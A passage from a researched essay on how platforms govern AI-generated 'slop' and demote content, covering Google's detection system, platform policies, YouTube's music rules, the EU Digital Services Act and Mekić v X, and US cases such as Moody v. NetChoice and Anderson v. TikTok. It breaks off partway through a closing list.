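Google's researchers described a far larger operation in June 2026. The abstract of *Scalable Detection of Adversarial Synthetic Slop and Coordinated Media Abuse* (Liu, Orten and colleagues, 2026) reports that a system working on a "major Online Video Platform" terminated 50,000 clusters of accounts, containing 130,000 channels, in six months. *Sick of A.I. Slop?* (Schonauer, 2026) notes that The New York Times reported the figure in August. Many people assumed that the platform was YouTube, but Google has not confirmed it, according to Outlook Respawn.

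The full paper, by Mathur, Liu and colleagues, describes a system that groups accounts probably controlled by the same person or program, based on signals such as when they upload and how they connect to the platform. It also looks for shared templates in their videos. When both checks find a match, a language model summarizes the frames, sound and transcripts, and a second stage uses the summaries to classify each channel. The system acts automatically on the highest scores, clears channels that look authentic, and sends doubtful ones to human reviewers.

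Judging groups of accounts instead of single videos suits a company that wants to avoid matters of taste. Mathur and colleagues say that requiring a cluster protects individual artists who experiment with AI. But the 50,000 clusters contained 130,000 channels, an average of 2.6, so many must have had only two or three. A cluster that small could be a spam operation or a creator with a main channel and a second one for clips. Jim Louderback, who writes a newsletter on the creator business, gives a similar warning, reported by Fstoppers, that legitimate media companies also commonly use shared templates and coordinated upload times.

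The paper reports an overturn rate below 1 percent. It also reports that automatic decisions against stories read by an artificial voice were right 95 percent of the time and caught 83 percent of the offending cases. If 200 of 1,000 channels were offenders, the system would catch 166 and wrongly flag about 9 others. The two rates can both be accurate, because the requirement for a cluster may remove many of the errors, and some owners may never appeal, which would leave their cases out of the overturn rate.

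The 130,000 figure is uncertain. It does not appear in the full paper, and by September 2026 Google's research site carried a different abstract, under the names of Liu, Tan and Liu (2026). That abstract described a system "designed for" video platforms and reported a test on 16,250 candidate channels a week, with false positives below 0.05 percent, or at most about 8 channels in each batch. The change does not prove that the original figure was wrong, since Google may have preferred not to publish operational data. But outsiders cannot check how many channels the system shut down, or on which site.

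A companion paper, *The Synthetic Gap* by Mathur, Zhao and colleagues, goes further toward judging content. It describes an AI investigator that looks for breaches of a policy's "spirit" as well as its wording, and reports gaps in the policy for review. Such a tool could catch spammers who study the rules closely, but it would also give more power to whoever decides what the spirit is. The paper lists ways to measure the tool's accuracy but gives no results.

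### What other platforms did

Before most of these changes, a team led from the University of Chicago surveyed how 40 popular platforms were handling AI-made content (Gao, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026, *Governance of AI-Generated Content*). Half the platforms came from an earlier study of moderation rules and half from a ranking of the most visited websites. Between April and June 2025, the team used software to collect 2,518 pages of rules, help articles and announcements that mentioned AI. Two researchers checked every page, kept 431 passages about AI-made content and coded them by theme. They found that 27 of the 40 platforms explained how they governed such content, and that the approaches fell into six types.

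| Approach | Platforms |
| --- | --- |
| Applying existing rules, such as bans on impersonation, to AI-made content | 25 |
| Asking users to disclose AI-made content, or labeling it | 18 |
| Giving users information about it or control over how much they see | 17 |
| Limiting what the platform's own AI tools produce and how people share it | 14 |
| Limiting the income it can earn | 6 |
| Restricting it for reasons such as ownership, value or quality | 5 |

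Unlike the rarest approach, the most common ones require no new opinion about lawful content. The study did not count YouTube among the six platforms limiting income because the researchers finished collecting pages just before YouTube renamed its rule. The study records what companies said at one moment, not what they enforced. One of its nine authors works at Google.

The researchers also found that only nine platforms defined AI-generated content. TikTok's definition includes anything that machine learning has "generated or modified", while the Japanese art site Pixiv counts only work in which AI did most or all of the production. A hand-painted portrait with an AI-sharpened background would need a label under TikTok's definition but not under Pixiv's.

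By August 2026 many more companies had acted, according to Hutchinson (2026), in *Can the apps stop AI slop?*. They chose quite different judges:

- LinkedIn let users report comments as slop. 404 Media's *AI Slop* gives the button's label as "Seems Like AI Slop".
- Snapchat stopped recommending wholly AI-generated videos in Spotlight, its public video feed, however good they were.
- Pinterest let users reduce the amount of AI-made content in their feeds.
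- TikTok expanded its labels and its teaching materials on AI. Particle News reports that it had labeled at least 1.3 billion videos and was testing a slider for reducing them.
- X limited the income that creators could earn from AI-made deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or recordings.
- Instagram let users stop others from remixing their posts with AI, and withdrew an option to generate images of other people by tagging their profiles.

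A label gives viewers information and leaves the decision to them. Settings also leave the decision to viewers, but few people change them, so a slider probably has little effect on most feeds. Snapchat's rule applies to everyone, and it also doesn't require the company to judge quality. It disadvantages people who make good AI videos and anyone whose video Snapchat wrongly identifies as wholly AI-made.

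Meta could also rely on Facebook's older rule against copied material, which applies whether or not anyone used AI. Such rules are easier to defend than a rule against dullness because the company can usually point to an original, but AI slop often has no original. Mathur and colleagues explain that the software produces a unique version each time, which defeats systems that look for exact copies.

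### Music, December 2026

On December 4, 2026, YouTube announced that it was excluding fully AI-generated tracks from the subscription revenue it shares with musicians. Waleed Diab, who runs its business dealings with the recorded music industry, told Flynn (*YouTube cracks down on AI-generated music*, 2026) that such tracks could still earn advertising money. YouTube was also recommending low-quality AI music less often and labeling YouTube Music songs in which AI played a significant role.

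YouTube can apply the payment rule without judging any song. Subscription money goes into a shared pool, so paying one track leaves less for the others. Suppose the pool is $1 million for 100 million plays, of which 10 million are of AI tracks. Each play earns 1 cent, and the AI tracks earn $100,000. If YouTube excludes them, the other tracks earn about 1.11 cents a play. Musicians can object to sharing the pool with AI tracks even if those tracks are excellent.

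YouTube departed from that argument by judging the quality of AI music as well as its origin. Stereogum's *YouTube Demonetizes AI Music* (2026) quotes the company's aim to reduce the spread of "low quality tracks generated by AI", and a summary of the announcement in Hutchinson's *YouTube demonetizes AI-generated music* (2026) quotes its wish to promote "high-quality music made by humans". Hutchinson expects disputes over what counts as fully generated. One test would be a singer who writes the lyrics and has software do the rest.

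Other services went further. Tidal, which had already cut off royalties for fully AI-generated music, announced a ban starting December 9. Deezer excludes such music from recommendations, and Spotify restricts how it recommends AI-generated artists. Diab said that YouTube was more reluctant to ban whole categories because, as a site for users' own uploads, it wants to leave room for new things that could find an audience.

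### The companies that sell the tools

Diab's explanation may be sincere, but Google also makes Lyria, a music generator. He told Flynn that nobody should lose income or recommendations for using Lyria or a rival product. Google therefore supplies tools for making AI content, pays creators whose AI videos attract viewers, and decides which of those creators have made slop. Google's position is common. Gao and colleagues found that 17 of the 40 platforms offered their own AI tools, and 14 of those had tools for making creative content.

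Advertising payments explain much of the supply of AI slop. Michigan Public (2025) interviewed a student named Garilao, who made videos in an hour or two each with ChatGPT, the video generator Kling and other software. In one month, Garilao's best, the videos earned $9,000 from Google's advertising program, more than a year's pay in the entry-level jobs available after graduation. Jason Koebler of 404 Media told the station that the volume of slop was crushing human creators.

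YouTube's rule is what one would expect from this conflict of interest. A company that sells AI tools has reason not to treat AI-made content as bad in itself, and equally good reason to act against the worst of it before advertisers and viewers leave. A rule that permits AI as long as the creator adds enough "perspective" serves both purposes. But a company with no AI tools to sell could sensibly adopt the same rule, since some people do make good things with AI, so the wording alone doesn't prove YouTube's motive.

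How each service earns its money is better evidence. Creative Bloq's *If Apple and Spotify are cracking down on AI slop* asks why YouTube had not kept up with them. A subscription service gains little when a machine-made song replaces a human one, and the replacement annoys the record companies the service depends on. A service funded by advertising can earn money from every minute of slop people watch. YouTube made the same division within its own business in December, when it cut AI music off from subscription money but left it the advertising money. Fairness to musicians explains why YouTube cut off the subscription money, but it does less to explain why YouTube left the advertising money.

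However, YouTube gave up whatever it would have earned from future views of the 16 channels, which already had billions of views if Kapwing's count is right.

### Can a rule about production avoid a judgment of worth?

A company might argue that if it asks how someone made a video, it doesn't have to judge whether the video is good. Templates, upload rates and the use of AI are facts, at least in principle. They have no political side, and a reviewer in any country can look for them.

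| Channel | Wholly AI-made? | Built on a template? | "Off-putting"? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A teacher's daily chess puzzle, always in the same layout | No | Yes | No |
| Original bedtime stories, written and animated by AI at one person's direction | Yes | No | No |
| AI-made kittens rescued from a new flood every day | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A man who films himself putting puppies in danger and then saving them, in varied settings | No | No | Yes |

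Most people would probably object to the last two channels and keep the first two. A ban on wholly AI-made video removes the stories but misses the man with the puppies. A ban on templates also misses him, and it removes the chess teacher. Only the "off-putting" rule picks out both of the channels people would object to, because it is a judgment of worth.

YouTube's exceptions also require someone to judge what the videos contain. A chess teacher can keep earning money if each puzzle is "materially varied", and a storyteller can if the stories carry an authentic perspective. These exceptions make the rule fairer, but they also move it further from a neutral test of how videos are made.

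A rule about how content is made works better when the objection is also about how it is made. Musicians who do not want to share subscription income with software would object even if its songs were good. A viewer who takes medical advice from an invented doctor has been misled about who is speaking, even if the advice is sound. A company can enforce such rules without ranking anyone's work, although it still has to explain why human musicians or experts deserve the protection.

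## The European Union's duty to explain demotion

A YouTube creator who loses advertising income notices when the payments stop, but users whose posts a platform has demoted may never find out. In August 2023 the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) began requiring the largest platforms to tell these users about the demotion and the reason for it. This is a problem for companies that like demotion partly because they can use it without giving a reason.

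### Why users cannot tell

A user who suspects that X has dropped an account from its search results can check by asking a friend to search for it. Demotion in recommendations is much harder to prove, as Leerssen (2024) points out in *The DSA's first shadow banning case*, and a user who sues may have to prove it.

Suppose a user's posts average 1,000 views with a standard deviation of 1,000. The platform then cuts the reach of every post by 30 percent, so both figures fall to 700. Under a common statistical test, the drop of 300 views is significant if it is at least twice its standard error, √((1,000² + 700²)/n), where n is the number of posts in each period. That takes about 66 posts before the cut and 66 after it. Someone who posts three times a week would need about five months to make the second 66. Even then, the user would know only that reach had fallen, which also happens when followers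 lose interest.

Users therefore guess why a post did badly. Steen, Yurechko and Klug (2023) interviewed 19 TikTok creators for *You Can (Not) Say What You Want* and found that the creators tried to anticipate how the software would read their videos and changed their wording to get past it, for example by writing "le$bean" for "lesbian". Such guesses tend to seem right whether or not they are, because a creator usually starts to worry after an unusually bad post, and the next one would probably have done better anyway. A creator who also changed a word then blames the old word for the bad result.

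### What the Act requires

The DSA defines content moderation as work aimed at detecting and dealing with illegal content or content that is incompatible with a platform's terms. The definition includes measures that affect a post's visibility, with demotion and demonetization among the examples, so a platform cannot claim that moderation only means deletion. The Council of the EU (2022) published the final text, in which these duties bear most on demotion:

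| Provision | What the company must do | Which companies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Article 14 | Describe in its terms any restrictions on users' content, including its automated tools, and apply them with regard for free expression | All intermediary services |
| Article 17 | Send a statement of reasons to a user whose content it restricts | Hosting services, including platforms |
| Article 20 | Accept free complaints for at least six months, and not leave the decisions to software alone | Platforms, except small firms |
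| Article 21 | Cooperate with a certified outside body if the user takes the dispute there | Platforms, except small firms |
| Article 24 | Send its statements of reasons to a public database | Platforms, except small firms |
| Article 27 | Publish its main ranking criteria and explain their relative importance | Platforms, except small firms |
| Articles 34 and 35 | Assess and reduce "systemic risks" arising from its service | Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU |

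Article 17 is the most demanding provision for a company that prefers to act quietly. The statement it requires must tell the user what the platform did and, where relevant, for how long. It must also give the facts behind the decision, the law or term at issue, any use of automation and the ways to appeal. The user must have it by the day the restriction starts, "regardless of why or how it was imposed". The article exempts "deceptive high-volume commercial content", which is roughly spam.

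The other remedies depend on the platform telling the user about the demotion. The six-month period for complaints starts when the platform informs the user, but users are unlikely to complain about a decision they do not know about. If a complaint fails, the user can turn to an outside body at little or no cost, though the platform does not have to accept the result. The user can also go to court at any stage.

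Article 27 is more general. X could probably comply by explaining that predicted replies raise a post's rank, without telling any author that a particular post had dropped.

### When a platform owes a reason

Article 17 applies only if the platform restricted a post because it was illegal or incompatible with the platform's terms. Yet Facebook and YouTube have often demoted "borderline" posts while maintaining that the posts broke no rules. A company could therefore argue that it owes the author no explanation.

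Article 14 weakens that argument. If YouTube's terms provide for demoting borderline videos, a creator can argue that a demoted video was incompatible with the terms. If the terms do not provide for it, YouTube risks breaching Article 14.

Ordinary ranking is a harder case because every feed puts some posts below others. One workable test is whether the platform first scored a post by predicted engagement and then lowered the score because of something about the post. In the earlier example, X's new weights cut the quarrelsome political post's score from 0.30 to 0.13. If X had instead kept the old weights and halved the score as a penalty, the post would have scored 0.15. Both scores put the post below the photograph of the dog, but X would owe the author a reason only for the penalty, and only if the penalty was based on its terms.

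The table gives one interpretation of how Article 17 applies to methods that platforms have used. Courts have tested little of it.

| Method | Does the author get a statement? | Why |
| --- | --- | --- |
| YouTube stops paying a channel for "inauthentic" videos | Yes, unless they are deceptive commercial spam | Article 17 covers payments |
| Meta demotes a post that fact-checkers rated false | Probably | Meta acts on a published rule about the post's content |
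| YouTube demotes a "borderline" video | Disputable | By YouTube's account, the video breaks no rule |
| Meta limits all political posts | Disputable | Politics does not violate the terms |
| Facebook demotes posts after two reshares | Probably not | The rule concerns how a post spreads |
| Facebook gives comments less weight when ranking | No | Only the general disclosure in Article 27 applies |

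The more openly a company judges a post, the more clearly it owes the author an explanation. This gives companies a new reason to prefer indirect methods, even though legislators wanted more openness.

Platforms might also try to avoid the duty by using the exception for spam. The preamble describes spam as "inauthentic use of the service" and gives bots and fake accounts as examples, but the videos that YouTube calls "inauthentic" need not involve either. The chess teacher with the daily puzzle deceives nobody, so YouTube should still have to explain its decision to the teacher. Leerssen thinks judges might eventually read the exception broadly if the duty became too burdensome, but he doesn't expect this soon.

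### Mekić v X

Danny Mekić, a Dutch legal academic and privacy activist with about 20,000 followers, paid for X's Premium service. On October 11, 2023, he posted about a news report on criticism of an EU plan to scan private chats for child abuse images. X's software flagged the post as possible child abuse material, and X restricted his whole account. It stopped suggesting his name when others typed it, removed his posts from search results, and hid them from the timelines of people who did not follow him.

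X did not tell him. Two days later, other users reported that they could not find him, and he wrote to the company. In court, X relied on three messages.

| Date | What X wrote | What the court thought of it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 15, 2023 | A specialist would review his request and might reply "in select cases" | It contained none of the required information |
| November 14, 2023 | X has software that looks for child abuse material and may limit the reach of posts | Mekić disputed receiving it, and it was too general anyway |
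| January 12, 2024 | His post had triggered a temporary restriction, which X lifted after finding that the post broke no rule | It did not describe the extent of the restriction or how to appeal |

The third message, from X's lawyers, came 91 days after Mekić first asked. By then he had sued, representing himself in an EU procedure for claims of up to €5,000.

X argued that the user could still use the main functions of the service, and that its terms allowed it to withdraw paid features at any time. The Amsterdam District Court (2024) held that such a term was unfair to consumers and that X had broken its contract. X also argued that Article 17 concerns specific posts, while it had restricted an account. The judge replied that hiding an account also hides its posts. Finally, X said that it handles too many posts to explain every restriction. It gave no evidence for this, and the judge thought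 a large platform should make more effort than a small one.

The court therefore found that X had breached Article 17. But it refused to formally declare the breach, because Mekić now knew the reason for the demotion and had claimed no harm from the breach. It also refused to order X to provide a proper statement of reasons, since he had obtained the information by suing. The formal order declares only a breach of contract, although Golunova (2024) writes in *District Court of Amsterdam rules that X has violated the DSA* that the court declared violations of the DSA.

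Mekić received $1.87, the price of about six days of his $9.68 monthly subscription, plus €162.43 in costs. The court also ordered X to give him a proper contact point, with a penalty of €100 for each day of delay.

The ruling makes it hard for a platform to claim that a hidden account falls outside Article 17. But it gives platforms little reason to notify users unprompted, because X lost on the law and paid almost nothing. Courts can award more under other laws. Leerssen mentions a Belgian court that awarded a member of the European Parliament €27,279 over wrongful, undisclosed restrictions by Meta. That court applied the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, to events before the DSA took effect.

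### Does explaining a restriction help people evade it?

In the oldest form of shadowbanning, a forum hid a troll's posts from everyone except the troll, so that the troll would keep posting instead of opening a new account. Techdirt, an American technology blog, objects that Article 17 effectively outlaws this tool and leaves websites without a good way to deal with people who abuse them.

X made a related argument in a second case. Mekić brought it under the GDPR, which entitles people to the data a company holds about them. According to Pinsent Masons' *Dutch court emphasises need for transparency in digital moderation decisions*, the court ordered X to explain the automated decision and hand over his labels, his "reputation scores" and his records from Guano, the system in which X logs moderation actions. X offered part of this if Mekić signed a confidentiality agreement, but he refused.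 The court kept a penalty of €4,000 a day in force, though Mekić had told X he would not collect it for the time being.

X appealed, claiming that the full notes would reveal trade secrets and help people get around its systems. The appeal court ruled on April 14, 2026. By then, Mekić had received only about 10 percent of his data, according to MLex's *X must grant user access to his own data* (2026). ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026) reports that the judges read the unredacted notes themselves and asked, part by part, what harm disclosure would do.

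- For the labels that mark content as unsuitable for work, X pointed to a general risk of evasion but could not explain why showing them to this user would cause it.
- For the spam filter, the notes contained only a few labels, some of them out of date.
- For the advertising system, the labels showed a level of reliability but not how X had calculated it.
- For automated actions, X could withhold the exact times, because bot operators could use them to learn how fast its systems respond. The day was enough for Mekić.

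Three Amsterdam researchers, Irion, Leerssen and Metikoš (2025), had made a similar distinction in *Het inzagerecht ex art. 15 AVG en het beroep op gerechtvaardigde belangen*, an expert opinion for the appeal. They argue that Guano records show the results of moderation and not the logic behind them. They were not paid for the opinion and had no stake in the outcome. Leerssen also wrote the commentary on the first case.

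Telling users the result of a filter without revealing its logic meets X's objection better than Techdirt's. A spammer who learns that a filter caught one message still has to work out why, but secretly demoting a troll stops working once the troll finds out. The spam exception doesn't cover someone who insults strangers with no commercial purpose. Forums therefore lose a way to handle trolls, although they can still suspend them openly. But secrecy also makes mistakes harder to correct. Mekić was not a troll, and the same secrecy kept him from correcting X's error.

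### What the public database shows

Platforms must also send their statements of reasons, without personal data, to a database that anyone can search. In *Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU*, Drolsbach and Pröllochs (2023) collected 156 million statements that eight platforms filed in the database's first two months, from late September to late November 2023. Removals made up 55 percent of the actions, demotions 25 percent and account suspensions 15 percent. That implies about 39 million demotions, or more than 600,000 a day. Pinterest mostly demoted posts, while most of the others mainly removed posts or suspended accounts.

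Platforms often gave vague reasons for their actions. They attributed 99.8 percent of them to their own terms and 0.2 percent to the law. In 49 percent of cases, they chose the category "scope of platform service", which means little more than that the content did not belong on the platform. Another 28.5 percent fell under illegal or harmful speech. Platforms rarely cited misinformation, although they had spent much of the previous decade looking for ways to reduce it.

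X's entries were the oddest. It filed 270,000 statements for about 100 million EU users, while TikTok filed 100 million for about 150 million users. X classified all of its actions as responses to illegal content and all of its decisions as made without automation. It did not separate removals from demotions, and the reason it gave for 71 percent of its actions was "not suitable for work", for which its rules allowed either penalty. Readers therefore could not tell whether X had deleted a post or demoted it, which is the first thing a statement of reasons must specify.

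X restricted Mekić's account during those two months. In a letter, it attributed the restriction to automated software, yet it reported no automated decisions to the database. It seems to have filed either no statement about him or an inaccurate one.

The database let two researchers expose X's implausible reporting within months. Critics can fairly object, though, that statements on this scale inform nobody, since no one will read 156 million entries and no one can check whether a reason fits when the database leaves out the posts. The statement sent to the user is meant to explain the decision to that person, and one specific sentence would have spared Mekić a lawsuit. Drolsbach and Pröllochs blame the inconsistencies on platforms' different readings of their duties, and suggest that regulators give clearer instructions. The Act lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, set common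 templates. The study covers only the opening weeks, when platforms were new to the system, so their reporting may have improved since.

### Enforcement so far

The Commission, which supervises the largest platforms, opened proceedings in 2024 against Facebook and Instagram that cover their demotion of political content and their compliance with Article 17. The case could settle whether a platform that limits a whole category of lawful posts must send each author a statement of reasons. Meta began lifting its limits on political content in January 2025, before the Commission had decided.

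Two later actions dealt with related issues. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram did not let users explain themselves or submit evidence when they appealed against moderation decisions. That December it fined X €120 million over its paid verification badges, its advertising archive and researchers' access to data.

A private lawsuit forced Meta to change how it offers users control over ranking. The DSA requires the largest platforms to offer a feed that does not rely on a profile of the user. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, complained that Facebook and Instagram users had trouble finding this option and saving it permanently. The Amsterdam District Court ruled on October 2, 2025. Meta appealed, but changed its interface for Dutch users in January 2026, according to DSA Observatory's *Ineffective by design* (2026). Few people change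 such settings, so the direct effect on most feeds is probably small. But Meta can hardly present the feed as the user's choice if the setting does not last.

### Do the risk duties push platforms to suppress lawful speech?

The largest platforms must also reduce risks to elections and public debate, public health, minors and fundamental rights, and changing how they rank content is one way to do it. Much of the content that contributes to these risks is lawful. The Act leaves each company to decide which lawful posts contribute to them, which requires the kind of value judgment that companies try to avoid.

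The penalties are lopsided. The Commission can fine a company up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover for failing in these duties, while X's mistake about Mekić cost it about €164. If one in 10,000 wrongly restricted users sued and won that much, each mistake would cost the company less than 2 cents on average, so a company in doubt would find it cheaper to demote. American officials go further and call the Act censorship.

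The European Commission has answered this concern in a reply to a member of the European Parliament. Platforms must count harm to free expression among the risks they assess, so a policy that suppresses lawful speech can breach the Digital Services Act. The Commission also promised to enforce the law "regardless of the political views expressed by users". Since August 2025, under the separate European Media Freedom Act, the largest platforms have also had to send news organizations and other media providers a statement of reasons when suspending or restricting their content.

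The text of the DSA supports the Commission on the first point, but platforms still risk more by limiting too little than by limiting too much. A regulator can notice a dangerous rumor that a platform failed to limit. It is much less likely to notice that a platform demoted a lawful post, and so is the post's author unless the platform explains what it did. The duty to protect free expression therefore depends heavily on Article 17, which X ignored in Mekić's case.

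Leerssen sees the case as a warning about the proposal Mekić criticized, which would give platforms new duties to detect child abuse material. X's software was scanning for such material when it restricted an account for quoting an objection to the plan. Leerssen credits the DSA with helping users find and correct errors like this one, but argues that adding new duties to moderate will produce more of them.

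## American law: neutrality demands and the right to curate

The European Union requires platforms to explain their judgments about lawful posts. In 2021, Texas and Florida passed laws to stop platforms from making some of those judgments, and courts have blocked the main provisions of both. American law gives companies far more protection for judging content than European law does, but one appeals court decided in 2024 that a company can lose part of that protection when a feed reflects the company's own choices.

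### Section 230's two protections

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 was largely a response to one court case. Prodigy, an early online service, removed offensive posts and advertised itself as suitable for families. When an anonymous user accused the brokerage Stratton Oakmont of fraud, the firm sued Prodigy. In 1995 a New York judge treated Prodigy as the publisher of the post because it moderated its message boards. Four years earlier, another judge had found its rival CompuServe, which did not review posts, not liable. Together, the rulings made it safest for a service to remove nothing. According to The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, Congress wanted both to help the internet grow and to protect users from offensive material.

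The first protection, subsection (c)(1), prevents courts from treating a service as "the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. If a user posts a lie about a dentist, the dentist can sue the user but not Facebook. The second, (c)(2), covers a service that in good faith restricts material it "considers to be" obscene, violent, harassing "or otherwise objectionable", even if the material is lawful speech (*47 USCS § 230*). If Facebook demotes the post and its author sues, this protection applies.

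Section 230's two protections, (c)(1) and (c)(2), overlap. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230* notes that an influential appeals court ruling, *Zeran v. America Online*, read (c)(1) to cover a publisher's usual editorial decisions, including whether to withdraw or postpone content. Courts disagree about how far "otherwise objectionable" in (c)(2) extends. The campaign group FreedomWorks argues in *How Big Tech gets away with censorship* that it should cover only the kinds of material the Act regulates. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected both that reading and one that would cover whatever a company wants to block.

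Neither protection requires neutrality, although politicians often say otherwise. In 2018 Senator Ted Cruz told Mark Zuckerberg that Section 230 protected Facebook only if it was a "neutral public forum". The closest support in the statute is a finding that the internet offers a forum for diverse political discourse, but that finding sets no condition for protection. In 2019 Senator Josh Hawley proposed a bill that would have made large companies prove their political neutrality to keep the protection. The bill would have been unnecessary if the law already required neutrality.

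The second protection, (c)(2), depends on what the company considers objectionable, so it assumes that the company has opinions about content. A company that demotes every post after two reshares and insists that it has no view of any of them fits (c)(2) badly and would have to rely on (c)(1).

### The Texas and Florida laws

Both states passed their laws after the big platforms suspended Donald Trump in January 2021. The table follows the summary in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024).

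| | Texas (HB 20) | Florida (SB 7072) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Companies covered | Social media platforms with over 50 million monthly users | Platforms with over $100 million in yearly revenue or over 100 million monthly users |
| Main prohibition | "Censoring" users or posts on the basis of viewpoint, which includes demoting and demonetizing them | Demoting posts by or about political candidates, acting against news organizations because of their content, and applying rules inconsistently |
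| Duty to explain | Give the reason when removing a post, and decide appeals within 14 days | Send a "thorough rationale" within seven days |

Texas's lawyer told the Supreme Court that HB 20 would let a platform remove a whole category of posts. A platform could delete everything about Al-Qaeda, for example, but could not delete only the posts praising it. YouTube could not demote videos for promoting phony cures unless it also demoted videos that warned against them.

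Florida's rule on candidates is harder to follow. It forbids a platform to place posts by or about a candidate "ahead of, below, or in a more or less prominent position than" others, but every post in a feed is ahead of or below another. Techdirt's *Judge Says Florida's Social Media Law Is "Literally Impossible" To Obey* (2026) reports that Judge Robert Hinkle of the federal court in Tallahassee concluded that a platform could obey only by shutting down. Florida replied that the rule requires chronological order, but its wording contains no such requirement.

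### *Moody v. NetChoice*

NetChoice and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, trade groups whose members include Facebook and YouTube, sued Florida and Texas. They argued that the states' social media laws violated the First Amendment on their face, meaning as a whole and not just in particular uses. On appeal, the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida, held that a platform expresses its own views when it removes or demotes a post, but the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, held that content moderation is "not speech."

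On July 1, 2024, all nine justices agreed to set aside both rulings because neither court had tested the laws as a whole. To strike down an entire law on First Amendment grounds, a challenger must show that its unconstitutional uses substantially outweigh its constitutional ones. The lower courts had considered little besides Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's homepage, but the laws might also cover direct messages, Gmail's filters, customer reviews on Etsy or payments on Venmo. Rules for those services could be constitutional.

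Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion nevertheless explained how the First Amendment applies to the main feeds. It relied on three principles from older cases about newspapers, a utility company's newsletter and a parade:

- Choosing and arranging other people's speech is itself expression, so a state interferes with speech when it forces an editor to include what the editor would leave out.
- An editor keeps this protection even if it accepts nearly everything and rejects only a few messages.
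- A state cannot justify such interference by saying that it wants a better balance of views.

The majority used the second principle to answer the objection that Facebook carries almost any post. In one quarter of 2021, Facebook removed more than 25 million pieces of hate speech from the News Feed. The majority reasoned that the rules behind those removals give the feed its character, as an editor's choices do for an opinion page. Texas had said openly that it wanted to correct a mix of speech it considered skewed against conservatives, and the majority held that no state may pursue its "own vision of ideological balance" this way.

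In another of the Court's older cases, a shopping center had to admit students collecting signatures. The Congressional Research Service cites the case as a limit on the speech rights of hosts. The majority distinguished it because a shopping center's owner expresses nothing by letting people in.

### What the Court left open

Only five justices joined the whole opinion. Justice Samuel Alito, writing for himself and two others, called its discussion of the feeds nonbinding. The majority did not address feeds that respond "solely to how users act online", without any independent standard for content. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, one of the five, wondered whether a company still makes an expressive choice if it uses an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and relies on the tool to determine what is hateful.

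Writing for the privacy group EPIC, McBrien (2024) argues in *In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class* that the Court treated curation as expression only where it enforces a platform's published guidelines. On this reading, companies would have to prove that their other ranking choices qualify as expression.

On that reading, the indirect methods have the weakest claim to constitutional protection, although a law like HB 20 would not restrict most of them. The table applies both to earlier cases. Courts have not ruled on its rows, except to the extent that *Moody* covers the first.

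| Method | Would HB 20 forbid it? | Does the First Amendment protect it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| YouTube demotes videos that promote phony cures | Yes | Yes, on *Moody*'s reasoning |
| Facebook demotes publishers that users distrust | Disputable, since people may distrust a site for its views | Probably, because Facebook chose trust as its standard |
| Meta limits all political posts | Probably not, because it treats all viewpoints alike | Probably, because Meta chose the subject |
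| Facebook demotes posts after two reshares | No | Uncertain, because the rule has no standard for content |
| A feed ranks posts only by predicted engagement | No | The Court left this open |

In practice, few feeds would fall into the last row. X has handed most of its ranking to a model that learns from users' behavior, but its engineers still set the weights and filter out gore. Hinkle considered this kind of mixture in June 2026, when Florida argued that algorithms, not people, choose what users see. He found that people adopt the standards and build them into the algorithms, and that these play a significant role on all six platforms he examined. Techdirt quotes his conclusion that "the First Amendment applies to mixed curation".

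The Court also left open whether a state may require platforms to explain their decisions. The Eleventh Circuit thought explaining millions of decisions a day would be too burdensome and would discourage platforms from moderating. The Fifth Circuit thought companies could simply expand the complaint systems they already had. X made the burden argument to the Amsterdam court in the Mekić case and lost, but American courts could still strike down a duty much like the one the Digital Services Act imposes.

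### Where the cases stand

The orders blocking both laws stayed in place after *Moody*, according to *Moody Decision Confirms First Amendment Protects Online Platforms* (Sieff, Kumar and Gossett, 2024). On June 19, 2026, Judge Hinkle rejected Florida's main argument but refused to decide the case without a trial, because the plaintiffs still had to show that the law's unconstitutional applications outweigh its constitutional ones. His *Order Denying Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Florida, 2026) describes the law as viewpoint-based, citing the governor's signing statement and legislators' remarks. *Tech law fight continues into 2026* (Washington County News) gave September 8 as the trial date if the case got that far.

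In Texas, the parties were still arguing in August 2025 about which services HB 20 covers. NetChoice and CCIA also challenged part of a newer Texas law in their *Second Amended Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025). The same groups are fighting Texas over HB 18, a separate law that requires platforms to monitor and filter content, and won before a three-judge Fifth Circuit panel in July 2026. Calvert warned in *A Win for Social Media Platforms in Texas Is Marred* (2026) that Judge James Ho's dissent would undermine Section 230. On October 28 the full court threw out the panel's opinion and agreed to rehear the case, according to the Fifth Circuit's *Computer & Communications Industry Association v. Paxton* (2026).

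### *Anderson v. TikTok*

Nylah Anderson was ten when she died after trying the "Blackout Challenge", in which people choke themselves until they pass out. Her mother, Tawainna Anderson, sued TikTok, alleging that its software had put a video of the challenge on Nylah's "For You" page. A district court dismissed the case under Section 230. The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, revived it on August 27, 2024, eight weeks after *Moody*.

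In *Tawainna Anderson v. TikTok Inc*, the Third Circuit held that Section 230 does not apply to TikTok's recommendation. Judge Patty Shwartz's opinion reasoned that (c)(1) protects a service only from claims about information that someone else provided. Because *Moody* had described a curated feed as the platform's own expressive product, the court treated the recommendation as TikTok's "first-party speech". It suggested that the result might be different for a video Nylah had found by searching. In a separate opinion, Judge Paul Matey went further and would have limited the immunity largely to hosting, as National Review explains.

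The ruling binds federal courts only in Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the US Virgin Islands. In February 2025 another appeals court, the Fourth Circuit, reached the opposite result. The daughter of a pastor murdered in the 2015 Charleston church shooting had sued Facebook for recommending racist material to the killer. The court held that arranging content is part of publishing it, so Section 230 barred her claim.

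### The dilemma in steps

Read together, *Moody* and *Anderson* seem to put a company in a bind.

1. The First Amendment protects a feed as a company's expression when the company applies its own standards to it.
2. A company that wants this protection should therefore say that the standards are its own.
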